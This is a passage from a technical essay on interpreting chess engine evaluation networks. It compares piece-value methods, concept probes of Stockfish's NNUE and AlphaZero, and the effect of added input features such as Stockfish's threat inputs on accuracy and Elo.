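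The knights' values have a similar problem. They were lowest on a1 and h1, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the knight's limited mobility in a corner. But a knight has just as few moves on a8 and h8, which did not have the lowest values. A white knight that reaches one of those squares has often just captured a rook. The values generally rose as knights approached the opponent's side, and the paper marks d5, e4, f5, f6 and g6 as important squares for White's knights. Chess players would agree with most of these, but the paper gives no error figure to show how well a square predicts the score.

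In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) do give error figures, and their target is closer to a piece's own contribution. They used Stockfish 17 at depth 20 to calculate removal values for about 12 million pieces in 533,540 positions from classical games played by grandmasters in 2023. They made a second data set of similar size from Magnus Carlsen's games. About 1% of the values were missing, either because the removal was illegal or the engine's results varied between runs.

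Some of their networks saw only the piece, its colour and its square, as in Gupta and colleagues' design. Others also received 512 numbers summarising the whole board, which another network had learned to produce. The errors below are average differences from Stockfish's removal values, in centipawns, on games kept out of training:

| Input | Grandmaster games | Carlsen's games |
|---|---|---|
| Piece, colour and square | 78.0 | 83.2 |
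| The same plus the whole board | 65.5 | 72.7 |

A larger network didn't help when the input was only the piece and its square. This suggests that no single table could do much better than the first row, where the error still averages more than three quarters of a pawn. Adding the rest of the board to the input reduced the error by only 16% for the grandmaster games and 13% for Carlsen's. The board summary leaves out whose turn it is, which may account for some of the remaining error.

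A table doesn't capture how the rest of the position affects a piece's value. For example, a black bishop on g7 is blocked by White's pawns in one position and helps with an attack in another. The network given the whole board valued the blocked bishop at 453 centipawns and the attacking one at 950, while the networks given only the square valued both at 539.

Tang and colleagues also turned the median removal values into ordinary piece values. They compare them with values from AlphaZero's games, which come from Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. In pawns, the values from the different studies are:

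| Study | Data | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ubdip | Results of NNUE engine games | 3.16 | 3.28 | 4.93 | 9.82 |
| Pav | Results of human games | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Tomašev and colleagues | AlphaZero's games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Tang and colleagues | Removal values from Stockfish 17 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

Removal makes rooks and queens look much weaker than the other methods do. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish's scores now reflect the chances of winning. A player who is missing a knight is usually losing already, so missing a queen instead can't reduce those chances much further. If they are right, the low value for the queen comes from the scale of the scores, and the queen's entries in the first layer could still be large.

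Both studies get their values from networks that the researchers trained on Stockfish's scores, rather than by looking inside an NNUE. Tang and colleagues' scores also come from a search 20 single moves deep, so the piece may have moved long before the search reaches the position whose static evaluation determines the score. Of the methods tried so far, only the board that `eval` prints measures an NNUE's output without search.

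### One knight, four methods

The methods can disagree about the value of the same knight. Suppose an evaluation gives White 300 for a knight on f3, 900 for a queen, and another 100 for having both, because they attack well together. A position with both then scores 1,300. Suppose also that White has a queen in 70% of the positions in the data, whether or not there is a knight on f3.

| Method | Calculation | Value of the knight |
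|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1,300 − 900 | 400 |
| Regression | 300 + 0.7 × 100 | 370 |
| Shapley value | (300 + 400) ÷ 2 | 350 |
| Gupta and colleagues' average | 300 + 0.7 × (900 + 100) | 1,000 |

A network like Tang and colleagues' would learn to predict the removal value. Given only the knight and its square, it would output about 370, the average over positions with and without a queen, but given the whole board, it could get close to 400.

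Without the bonus of 100, the evaluation would be a plain table, and removal, regression and Shapley values would all give the knight's entry, 300. Gupta and colleagues' average would still include the queen, so it would be 930.

Differences between the values from the first three methods therefore indicate that the evaluation depends on combinations of pieces. In Sobczyk's position, the removal values add up to +16.19, whereas Shapley values for the same network must add up to +1.54 minus its score for the bare kings. Unless the network gives the bare kings an absurd score, the two methods must give different values for many of the pieces.

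## Testing for named chess concepts

Chess players usually explain a position through concepts such as king safety, passed pawns or the bishop pair, which depend on several pieces at once, rather than by giving each piece a value. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, looked for such concepts in the network of Stockfish 14.1. That version still contained the classical evaluation, so they could take definitions of the concepts from the classical code.

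They sampled 100,000 positions from a data set that Leela generated. For each, they recorded the classical terms, the classical score and the network's score, all without search. They then fitted two kinds of simple model. Surrogate models predicted the network's score from the classical terms, and concept probes predicted the terms from the network's internal values.

### The classical terms

The classical evaluation adds up 13 terms:

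| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces, including the squares they stand on |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, above all the bishop pair |
| Winnable | A reduction of the score in endgames that are hard to win, such as queen against rook |
| Passed pawns | The chance that pawns will promote |
| Mobility | How many safe squares the pieces can move to |
| Space | How many central squares a player holds securely |
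| Threats | Attacks on the opponent's weak points |
| King safety | Pawn shelter, weak squares and attackers around the king |
| Pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens | Five terms for good and bad placement, such as a rook on an open file |

Material can reach thousands of centipawns, king safety and passed pawns can reach hundreds, and the other concepts are usually smaller. Pálsson and Björnsson also defined their own yes/no concepts, such as whether White has doubled pawns or connected rooks.

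### How much of the score the terms explain

The simplest surrogate model used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Its piece values for the network were slightly below the textbook ones of 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, while those for the classical evaluation were slightly above, especially for the queen. In both evaluations, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the board emptied. These values describe the whole score, so we can't infer from them what is in the piece-square output or in any hidden unit.

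The next surrogate used all 13 classical terms. Pálsson and Björnsson measured its accuracy by r², the share of the variation in the score that the model explains. Perfect prediction gives an r² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. The surrogate's r² was 0.999 for the classical score, as expected because that score is the sum of those terms, and 0.497 for the network's score.

The 2023 paper calls this figure a sign of "considerable disagreement" between the evaluations, while Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), cites it as evidence that the network contains a substantial amount of knowledge that people can explain. Both descriptions are defensible, but the other half of the variation may also reflect knowledge that people can explain, because the surrogate can only add up fixed amounts. If an extra rook adds less to the network's evaluation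 when a player is already a queen ahead, the surrogate will miss that, although any chess player could explain it.

To find out which terms mattered most, Pálsson and Björnsson divided r² among them with Shapley values. The calculation is the same as for pieces, except that it adds terms to the surrogate model instead of pieces to the board. The last column below divides each of the network's values by their total:

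| Term | Classical score | Network's score | Share of the network's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 55% |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 25% |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 7% |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 5% |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 3% |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 3% |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| The five placement terms | 0.018 | 0.007 | 1% |

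Shapley values for r² should add up to the r² of the full model. The classical column adds up to 1.000, as expected, but the network's adds up to 0.749 instead of 0.497. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so the network's exact values need some caution.

Material makes up almost the same share of the total for both evaluations, at 55% and 57%. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material because 0.412 is less than 0.573, but the terms as a group also explain less for the network, so a lower value for each term is expected. King safety's share falls from 9% to 3%, so the lower total can't account for its whole drop.

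Winnable has a higher Shapley value for the network than for the classical score, but a lower weight in the surrogate model. This is probably because Winnable overlaps with other terms. It scales down a lead, so it also contains information about who is ahead. When the Shapley calculation leaves material out of the model, Winnable can partly replace it, which raises Winnable's Shapley value. Its weight in the full model reflects only what it adds when material is already included.

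Another surrogate combined piece counts with the yes/no concepts. Other things being equal, the network's score was higher for a player with the bishop pair, control of an open file, connected rooks or an opponent with doubled pawns. Pálsson points out that surrogates like these can only detect concepts that favour one of the players. For example, when each player has one bishop and the bishops are on opposite colours, a draw becomes more likely no matter who is ahead. A linear model can't represent that effect as a bonus or penalty for either player, even if the network takes it into account.

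None of this identifies particular weights. Spinnato notes that the results concern abstract concepts, not individual pieces or their squares. A probe comes closer to identifying particular weights.

### Finding the bishop pair in two hidden units

A linear probe predicts a concept from a weighted sum of many internal values. It can therefore find a concept that no single unit or weight displays. Take two hidden units with these totals:

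unit 1 = 0.1 + 0.2 × (number of my bishops) + 0.3 × (number of my queens)

unit 2 = 0.5 − 0.2 × (number of my bishops) + 0.3 × (number of my queens)

For simplicity, a bishop has the same weight on every square. Neither unit reaches a limit in these four cases:

| My pieces | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bishop | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| One bishop and a queen | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
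| Two bishops | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Two bishops and a queen | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Unit 1 alone can't identify the bishop pair, because its output is 0.5 with two bishops but 0.6 with one bishop and a queen. Unit 2 has a similar problem, because its output is 0.4 with two bishops and a queen and 0.3 with a single bishop. Subtracting one output from the other cancels the queen's effect. A probe that classifies a position as having the bishop pair whenever the difference is above 0.2 is right in every case.

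A bishop has a weight of 0.2 in one unit and −0.2 in the other. These weights are the same for the first and second bishop, so nothing in them suggests a pair. A real probe combines hundreds or thousands of units, so it can detect a concept spread across many of them.

The example also shows that a probe can identify the bishop pair correctly every time even if the network gives no bonus for it. Each bishop raises the difference by 0.4, so if the later layers used only this difference, the second bishop would be worth exactly as much as the first. A bonus needs something other than a plain sum, such as a third unit with a bias of −0.3 and a weight of 0.3 for each bishop, which outputs 0 with one bishop and 0.3 with two.

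A probe could detect the bishop pair from the input features alone, by checking whether a player has more than one bishop. Researchers therefore have to compare the accuracy of a probe inside the network with that of a probe on the input.

### Before and after the first layer

Pálsson and Björnsson made this comparison for eight of the classical terms. They trained one set of probes on the HalfKAv2_hm features and another on the values after the first layer. They didn't probe the later layers because those compress the information heavily and come in eight sets, only one of which the engine uses in any position. They used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They tested each probe on positions kept out of its training and repeated this for five different splits of the data.

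Every term was easier to predict after the first layer than before it. The r² for Winnable more than quadrupled, while the r² for Space barely rose. After the first layer, material was predicted most accurately, and threats and king safety least accurately. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network learns to represent these concepts. They also point out that Winnable was the second most important term for the network's score, while Space was among the least important.

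A linear probe on the input is a set of piece-square tables, since it gives each feature one weight and adds up the weights of the active ones. The accumulator totals are also sums over the features, so with unlimited data a linear probe on them could never beat one on the input. Any real advantage would have to come from the clipping, which lets a unit respond to combinations of pieces. The paper places the second set of probes after "the first linear layer" in one passage and after the first hidden layer in another, so it isn't clear whether they read the values before or after clipping.

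Limited data could also explain some of the improvement. A probe on the input has to learn a weight for each of 22,528 features per perspective, many of which occur in only a few of the 100,000 positions. There are far fewer hidden units, and the network learned their weights from billions of positions. If the network gives a knight similar weights on f3 and e3, a probe on the hidden units benefits from that similarity, while a probe on the input must learn about each square separately. The higher accuracy would still show that the first layer represents the board in a useful way, but not that it computes king safety or mobility.

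The 2023 study compared the trained network only with its input. An untrained network would also have been a helpful control. Pálsson notes that probes often do remarkably well on untrained networks, since even random weights can preserve a lot of information about the input.

The researchers also repeated the probes for each of the eight ranges of piece count. Material was easy to predict in every range. Passed pawns and Winnable were easier to predict with fewer pieces on the board. King safety and threats were difficult to predict overall, but less difficult with many pieces on the board or with five to eight pieces.

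Pálsson and Björnsson interpret the rise in r² for passed pawns as growing relevance to the network. But r² compares the probe's errors with how much the concept varies, so part of the rise could come from greater variation. With an average squared error of 100, r² is 0.5 if the concept's variance is 200 and 0.9 if it is 1,000. Passed pawns probably vary more in endgames, so r² could rise even if the network represented them no more precisely.

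### Decoding a concept and using it

In the bishop example, a perfect probe found a concept that had no special effect on the score. In 2024, Pálsson and Björnsson tested how often a probe's accuracy fails to match the concept's importance in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. Using Stockfish 15.1 and its official training script, they trained a regular network on all the data and six restricted networks on data that each lacked one concept. For instance, one restricted network saw no positions in which only one player has the bishop pair.

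Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one. The loss in Elo served as the measure of the concept's importance:

| Concept missing from the training data | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has the bishop pair | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one player has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one player has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Bishops of opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
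| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last concept was a control, which they invented because it should be irrelevant to good play.

Linear probes, decision trees, and small neural networks were trained on a million positions from Lichess games. Accuracy was highest for the queen advantage and lowest for the dark-square pawns, so accuracy was somewhat related to importance. But it was nearly the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the bishop pair lowered Elo twice as much as losing the knight pair.

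The table gives the correlation between importance and three measures based on the probes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure rises in exact proportion to importance:

| Probe | Accuracy in the regular network | Drop in accuracy when training leaves out the concept | Gain over an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
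| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The drop in a probe's accuracy when a concept was left out of training was the best guide to whether the regular network had learned that concept. Accuracy fell noticeably for the queen advantage and the bishop pair but stayed about the same for the less important concepts. For example, a probe could detect a knight-pair advantage almost as well in a network that had never trained on one, so its accuracy in the regular network is poor evidence that the network learned anything special about two knights.

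Six concepts are too few for firm conclusions about these correlations. At the usual 5% level, a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, which the three in the middle column do but none of those for plain accuracy do. A simple formula could predict the Elo loss for a concept left out of its fitting with an average error of 3.7 points using the neural-network probe's drop in accuracy, compared with 8.8 points using plain accuracy.

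Leaving out every position in which only one player has a queen weakens the measure of importance, because it also removes whatever else the network could have learned from those positions. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge this and checked the restricted networks for unexpected behaviour. The network trained without the bishop-pair positions undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without the queen positions valued a queen about half a pawn lower, so at least part of the effect was intended. They probed these networks after the second layer, because the input is still easy to recover after the first. The correlations therefore don't apply directly to the first-layer probes of 2023.

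One reply to the objection is that a linear probe on the first layer's output is a reasonable test of whether a concept is available to the rest of the network, although other methods are needed to test whether the network uses it. The probe calculates a weighted sum, and so does each unit in the next layer, so if the probe can detect a concept, a unit in the next layer could too.

Researchers have tried to run that test by changing the internal values. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar used probes to edit a chess-playing transformer's internal record of the board. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, and edits based on sparse autoencoders succeeded 41% of the time. Success was judged by whether the model's next moves were legal on the altered board. In this case the probes had found something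 that affected the model's moves.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess without search. A linear probe could tell whether a piece was pinned to its king, and it did much better than probes on the plain board or on an untrained model. Shifting the model's internal values in the probe's direction changed its evaluation, but an equally large shift in a direction for any alignment between a king and a long-range piece changed it more. The model's recommended move rarely changed. Without the comparison between the two directions, the first shift would have looked like good evidence that the model used its representation of pins.

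### Two readings of the king-safety result

King safety had weak results in each of the 2023 tests. It accounted for a small share of the explained variation, had a lower weight than in the classical score, and had one of the lowest probe accuracies. The network might have no real counterpart to the concept, or it might evaluate king safety differently from the hand-written code, perhaps better.

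Pálsson and Björnsson prefer the second explanation. They looked through positions in which the two evaluations disagreed about who had a clear advantage. In two of their published examples, the classical evaluation favoured the attacker mainly because of king safety. The network's evaluation slightly favoured the defender, which the researchers judge to be correct. They found that the classical evaluation often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately.

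The network's static score also favoured the right player in two positions with other threats, while the classical score did not. In one, White's knight can jump from e4 to f6 and attack both Black's king and a rook. In the other, Black's pawn on b3 will promote with check. A low probe score for the classical Threats term therefore can't mean that the network fails to account for threats.

These examples show that the network can evaluate attacks well, but not how often it does. The researchers chose them from positions where the evaluations disagreed strongly, and don't report how often each one was right. A deep search of all such positions could have measured this. Playing strength is only indirect evidence. Stockfish's wiki, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, puts the classical evaluation about 250 Elo behind current networks, but that difference reflects everything the networks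 do better, not just evaluating attacks.

A network could represent king safety well and still get a low probe score. Suppose half the variation in the hand-written king-safety term reflects real danger to the king and the other half comes from false alarms unrelated to that danger. If a network represented the real danger perfectly and the false alarms not at all, a probe for the hand-written term would reach an r² of only 0.5. The score would be higher if the network also represented some of the false alarms.

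The information could also be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. In their 2024 paper, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it, which it did almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the reconstructed board showed the queen and a neural-network probe could detect it. This limitation matters less for the first layer of an NNUE, because the next layer can also only take weighted sums of that layer's outputs. But several units in the next layer could each compute part of king safety, and later layers could combine those parts.

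Pálsson suggests adjusting the hand-written king-safety function until a probe can predict it as accurately as possible. If small changes to the function raised the accuracy a lot, that would be evidence that the network has its own version of the concept. The adjusted function would still have to measure what a chess player would call king safety. Otherwise it might turn into a copy of the network's whole evaluation.

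Another approach is to split the concept into simpler parts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, had the same difficulty with threats. Their probes predicted Stockfish's overall threats term only moderately well from AlphaZero's internal values, but were accurate on specific questions, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. AlphaZero's network therefore seemed to calculate threats, even if it valued them differently from Stockfish or spread the information widely. Similar probes for an NNUE could test whether the pawns in front of the king are intact, or how many pieces attack the squares around it. Nobody appears to have published such a breakdown.

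### AlphaZero and later networks

The AlphaZero study was the model for the work on Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues tested for the terms of Stockfish 8's classical evaluation and 116 concepts of their own. They trained linear probes on each of the AlphaZero network's 20 blocks of layers, at many stages of its training, and compared them with probes on the input and probes trained to predict random numbers. After ten blocks of a well-trained network, a probe could predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75. This isn't comparable with the 0.497 for the NNUE, because that figure measures how well Stockfish's terms predict the NNUE's score.

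AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so its agreement with human concepts is also better evidence than Stockfish's that a network can learn them independently. Some of the agreement between Stockfish's network and the classical terms could come from the classical evaluation itself, which supplied the starting piece values and, indirectly, some of the training scores.

An NNUE is also shallower than AlphaZero, so a probe can't follow a concept through as many stages. In AlphaZero, probes for a threatened checkmate became more accurate from block to block, which suggests that the network computes it in stages. The bishop pair was clearest in the middle and late layers, and only late in training, according to the summary in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026). Other concepts, including threats as a whole, were easiest to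 read in an early block and harder to read later. In an NNUE, whatever a probe finds after the first layer is only one step from named pieces and squares, which makes the weights easier to understand.

McGrath and colleagues point out that a layer can't add information that wasn't in the input, only make existing information easier to extract. This is also true of an NNUE. In effect, the 2023 probes measured how easily information could be extracted.

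They thought AlphaZero might have learned to look ahead because it was trained to predict moves as well as results. Pálsson and Björnsson's examples of forks and promotions suggest that learning to predict moves isn't necessary for this, because Stockfish's network learns only to score positions.

Most recent work on chess concepts uses transformers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks the internal values of a Leela network into sparse components instead of testing for concepts chosen in advance. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a transformer that plays at about 2750 Elo in ordinary chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order. A probe trained and tested on ordinary positions could miss such dependence on familiar set-ups.

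*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), another study of Leela, still takes its concepts from Stockfish 8, partly to allow comparison with McGrath and colleagues' results. Researchers have therefore continued to use the hand-written terms to describe other engines' networks after Stockfish deleted them.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have probed an NNUE. The 2023 results may not hold for current versions of Stockfish, which also have threat inputs. A probe on the input could now predict the classical Threats term much better than before, so a probe after the first layer would have less room to improve on it, even if the network represented threats better than earlier networks did.

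## Experiments that change what the network is given

A probe looks for a concept inside a trained network. Programmers can also add the concept to the input, train a new network and see whether it does better than the original. If a feature such as "my knight on f3 defends my pawn on e5" makes the scores much more accurate, the piece-square weights were probably not supplying that information well enough. If the accuracy hardly changes, the original network may already have had the information. Either conclusion can be wrong, because a new feature also changes the engine's speed, the number of weights and how easily the network trains.

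### Working out attacks from piece positions

In the March 2026 forum thread *NNUE incomplete?*, Bas asked whether the usual input omits something essential, since it records where the pieces are but not what they attack. Nguyen Hong Pham replied that attacks follow from the positions of the pieces, so a network could learn to work them out. Morgan Redding suggested supplying some relations anyway, such as whether a pawn is isolated, so that the network wouldn't waste capacity computing them.

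Both replies can be right, as a small example shows. Suppose a hidden unit has a bias of −0.3 and weights of 0.3 for my knight on f3 and 0.3 for my pawn on e5. Its output is 0.3 when both pieces are there and 0 when either is missing, so it detects that the knight defends the pawn. If the same unit also gets weights of 0.3 for a knight on c3 and a pawn on d5, so that it detects that defence too, it will also output 0.3 for a knight on f3 and a pawn on d5, although that knight doesn't defend that pawn. The network needs more units to avoid or correct such false positives. Defence by a rook, bishop or queen is even harder to detect, because any piece in between blocks it.

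The input therefore already contains the information, but the network uses hidden units to extract it. Adding a new feature tests whether a network with a given size and training method was already extracting that information well.

### Lombardo's feature sets

Lombardo (2024), in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*, ran a series of experiments that changed the network's inputs, for a thesis at the University of Buenos Aires. His basic network has 768 features, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour, and no king buckets. It has 512 hidden units per perspective and 32 in the next layer. He trained each network on 25.6 billion positions from the data for the first training stage of Stockfish 16.1's main network, leaving out positions where there was a check or the best move was a capture.

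Networks from otherwise identical training runs could differ by 30 Elo, so Lombardo trained four for each feature set and chose the strongest in a tournament. In the final matches, each engine had a tenth of a second per move and played at least 10,000 games.

He had first varied the size of the basic network. Doubling the hidden units from 512 to 1,024 reduced the error on positions kept out of training by 13%, but the gain of 8 Elo was within the margin of error. Doubling them again reduced the error by another 10%, but the rating fell by 10 Elo. A larger network predicts scores better but takes longer to run, so the engine searches fewer positions. The same trade-off applies to new features.

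Lombardo got the idea for his first new features from pictures of the network's weights. In one hidden unit, the rook weights formed a cross along a rank and a file. Other units had diagonal patterns or patterns resembling a knight's moves. He found that the weights of most units were related to how the pieces move, though he gives no count. He reasoned that a unit needed many weights to represent a line, and that a feature such as "a white rook on the fourth rank" would make lines easier to represent.

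He then tried features for pairs of neighbouring pieces on a line, such as a black rook directly above a white pawn on the a-file with only empty squares between them. His last set described mobility, either by marking each square that a kind of piece could move to or by counting its available moves. The table compares networks with these additions to the basic one:

| Added to the 768 basic features | New features | Change in error | Elo |
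|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks and files | 192 | −1.7% | −27.1 ± 4.1 |
| Diagonals | 360 | −1.5% | −26.1 ± 3.8 |
| Ranks, files and diagonals | 552 | −2.1% | −58.7 ± 3.7 |
| Neighbours on a rank | 1,152 | −3.2% | −38.2 ± 4.8 |
| Neighbours on a file | 1,152 | −6.0% | −8.4 ± 5.0 |
| Neighbours on ranks and files | 2,304 | −8.5% | −37.6 ± 4.9 |
| Number of available moves | 206 | −3.3% | −280.9 ± 5.6 |
| Squares the pieces can move to | 768 | −9.9% | −260.9 ± 5.4 |

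Every addition to the input made the scores more accurate but the engine weaker. The error fell by a tenth when Lombardo supplied the squares that pieces could move to. This suggests that the basic network lacked some useful information about mobility, although playing strength alone would point to the opposite conclusion.

The line features reduced the error very little because the basic network could already represent nearly everything they added. For example, giving "a white rook on the fourth rank" a weight of 0.2 for some unit has the same effect as adding 0.2 to that unit's weights for a white rook on each square from a4 to h4, except when two white rooks share the rank. At most, the line features could make training easier. Adding ranks and files reduced the error by 1.7%, while the four basic networks differed from one another by up to 0.8%. The experiment is therefore a weak test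 of Lombardo's reading of the pictures, since the cross-shaped patterns might be important to the network even though adding ranks and files as inputs barely helped.

The line features couldn't replace the piece-square features either. A network with only rank and file features was 384 Elo weaker than the basic network. It can't distinguish white rooks on a1 and h8 from white rooks on a8 and h1, because both pairs occupy the same two ranks and the same two files.

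No sum of piece-square weights can represent pairs of neighbours. Pairs on files reduced the error almost twice as much as pairs on ranks, and Lombardo found no clear reason for the difference. One possible reason is that pairs on files show which pawns are doubled or blocked and which rooks stand behind pawns.

Lombardo attributes the large losses from the mobility features to the extra accumulator updates. By his count, the basic features need an average of 1.58 updates per move, the move counts add 3.82, and the squares add 10.03. But ranks, files and diagonals together add 4.65, more than the move counts, and the engine lost only 59 Elo with them, compared with 281 with the move counts. So much of the loss from the move counts probably came from something else, such as the time needed to find the available moves in each position.

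The lower error doesn't show that the basic network couldn't learn about mobility, since doubling its hidden units reduced the error by more. The larger network may have learned about mobility from the piece positions, or it may have improved in some other way. Lombardo's conclusion that the basic features are hard to beat applies only to small feature sets. He left out sets with king buckets, such as those in Stockfish, because they were impractical for him to train.

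A smaller network benefited much more from named features. shubhxho's *Sable* describes an engine whose network has only 32 hidden units per perspective. Adding 166 features for mobility, pawn structure, open files, the bishop pair and king safety reduced the typical error from 161 to 130 centipawns. The network lost to the engine's hand-written evaluation by 165 ± 69 Elo over 200 games with only piece-square features, and beat it by 35 ± 34 Elo over 400 games with the added features. Each side searched 20,000 positions per move, so the slowdown from the added features didn't affect these results.

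shubhxho concludes that size was never the limitation, because networks with 16 to 128 hidden units were about equally accurate. Lombardo's error, however, kept falling as he increased the number from 256 to 2,048. The amount of training may explain the difference. Sable's network learned from about 3.4 million positions, against Lombardo's 25.6 billion. shubhxho found no benefit in going from 2 million positions to 3.36 million, but that is a narrow range. With so few examples, a network may not discover mobility for itself even if it has enough hidden units, so the gain from supplying it could largely be a gain in ease of training.

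### Threat inputs

Stockfish added relations between pieces to its input in November 2025, with the tenth version of its network architecture, SFNNv10. Each of these threat inputs represents a piece on a particular square attacking or defending another piece on a particular square. According to the commit message on NCM, the work took more than half a year, and earlier versions of the idea came from the engines Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess.

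The developers compared the new engine with the old one in games of different lengths. The first three gains below follow from the published wins, losses and draws. They have margins of about 1.5 to 3 Elo and are probably slightly too high, because such tests stop once the new version has done well enough:

| Test | Games | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| Short games | 63,424 | 2.0 |
| Long games | 27,876 | 3.8 |
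| Very long games | 12,458 | 7.0 |
| Long games on ARM processors | 73,728 | 13.9 ± 1.9 |

On ARM processors, the type used in most phones, the gain in long games was more than three times as large as in the ordinary test. A processor doesn't change what a network has learned, so the difference must come mainly from how quickly each kind of machine runs the old and new versions. The same improvement in the evaluation can therefore produce a gain of 2 Elo or 14 Elo, so neither number measures how much information about threats the old network was missing.

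Pohl (2025) wrote in *Stockfish TI is coming* that threat inputs reduced speed by 20–25% compared with a network of the same size without them. Later in the thread, Carl Bicknell was puzzled that the gain from threat inputs grew with thinking time, since he expected better evaluation to matter most when an engine searches few positions. A programmer called syzygy replied that the new version would play better if both versions searched the same number of positions, but needed enough time to make up for its lower speed.

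Stockfish's *Releases* (2026) notes that the accumulator shrank after threat inputs were added. The engine now plays better with fewer hidden units, which is better evidence than the Elo gains that the piece-square features had been using hidden units to work out attacks. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a smaller accumulator is also faster, and because each threat input adds its own list of weights, so a network with fewer hidden units can still have a great many weights.

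In *Threat inputs and engine eval stability* (2026), Aaron Munn reported that threat inputs brought no benefit to his modified version of Stockfish 16.1 and made its evaluations less stable. Chris Bao, who wrote the SFNNv10 commit, suspected a programming mistake. He said a match can show whether a change helps, but not whether it was implemented correctly. He also said that threat inputs slow an engine by a fixed amount, so they are worthwhile only in large networks. But a network can also be too large. Bao estimated that one with about 3,072 hidden units and threat inputs would be around 100 Elo weaker than one with about 1,024.

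### Features removed and added in 2026

In February 2026, SFNNv11 removed the threat inputs in which the second piece is a king. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026), this made the network 13 megabytes smaller and saved about 0.8 feature updates per accumulator update. Tests of 33,664 short games and 46,896 long ones found no loss of strength. SFNNv12 followed within two weeks and removed the remaining threat inputs involving kings (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458*, 2026).

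Some of the removed inputs exactly duplicated piece-square features, so this result doesn't show that attacks on the king are unimportant or that the network had learned to detect them. A king defends a neighbouring pawn whatever else is on the board, so "my king on g1 defends my pawn on g2" is true whenever the piece-square feature "my king on g1, my pawn on g2" is on. Similarly, "my king on g1, their knight on f3" means the knight is giving check.

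Bishops, rooks and queens are different because another piece can block their attack on a king. If nothing blocks it, the king is in check, and a static evaluation is of little use until the search has examined the replies. Lombardo and shubhxho both excluded such positions from training for similar reasons. An input for checks can therefore be useless even if the network has no other way of detecting them. The network still has inputs for threats near the king, such as a bishop's attack on the pawn on g2, and king safety may depend on several such attacks.

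SFNNv13, which doubled the width of the second layer in February, kept the same features. In 189,184 short games, it won 49,649 and lost 49,635, so there was no gain. Its results imply a gain of about 3 Elo in long games and about 4.5 in very long games with several processor threads. Adding threat inputs had also helped more in longer games, but SFNNv13's improvement came from extra capacity alone. A larger gain in longer games therefore doesn't show that the network has received information it lacked.

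In April, SFNNv14 added inputs for pawns that stand directly in front of other pawns. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026), the programmer anematode implemented them by treating a pawn as attacking the square in front of it, but only if another pawn is there. A white pawn on e4 and a black pawn on e5 now activate features for blocking each other, in addition to their piece-square features. The results imply a gain of about 2.5 Elo over 47,520 short games and 1.4 Elo over 123,756 long ones.

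This is one of the cleaner experiments in Stockfish's history, because the message describes no other change to the design. The relation is also simple, since it depends on two pawns and nothing can stand between them. A unit like the one for the knight on f3 could detect a single blocked pair, but the network would have to do this for every file and rank where pawns can meet. The small gain suggests that the old network didn't do this perfectly, or that the new one needs fewer units to do it. The gain also includes any difference from training a new network, which could be as large as the gain itself. Lombardo's identical runs differed by much more, although his training was far less refined than Stockfish's.

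Stockfish 19, released in September, uses SFNNv16. According to the announcement, the network's new pawn-pair features increased strength, and removing redundant threat inputs made the program smaller. The announcement gives no separate Elo figure for either change and doesn't mention SFNNv15.

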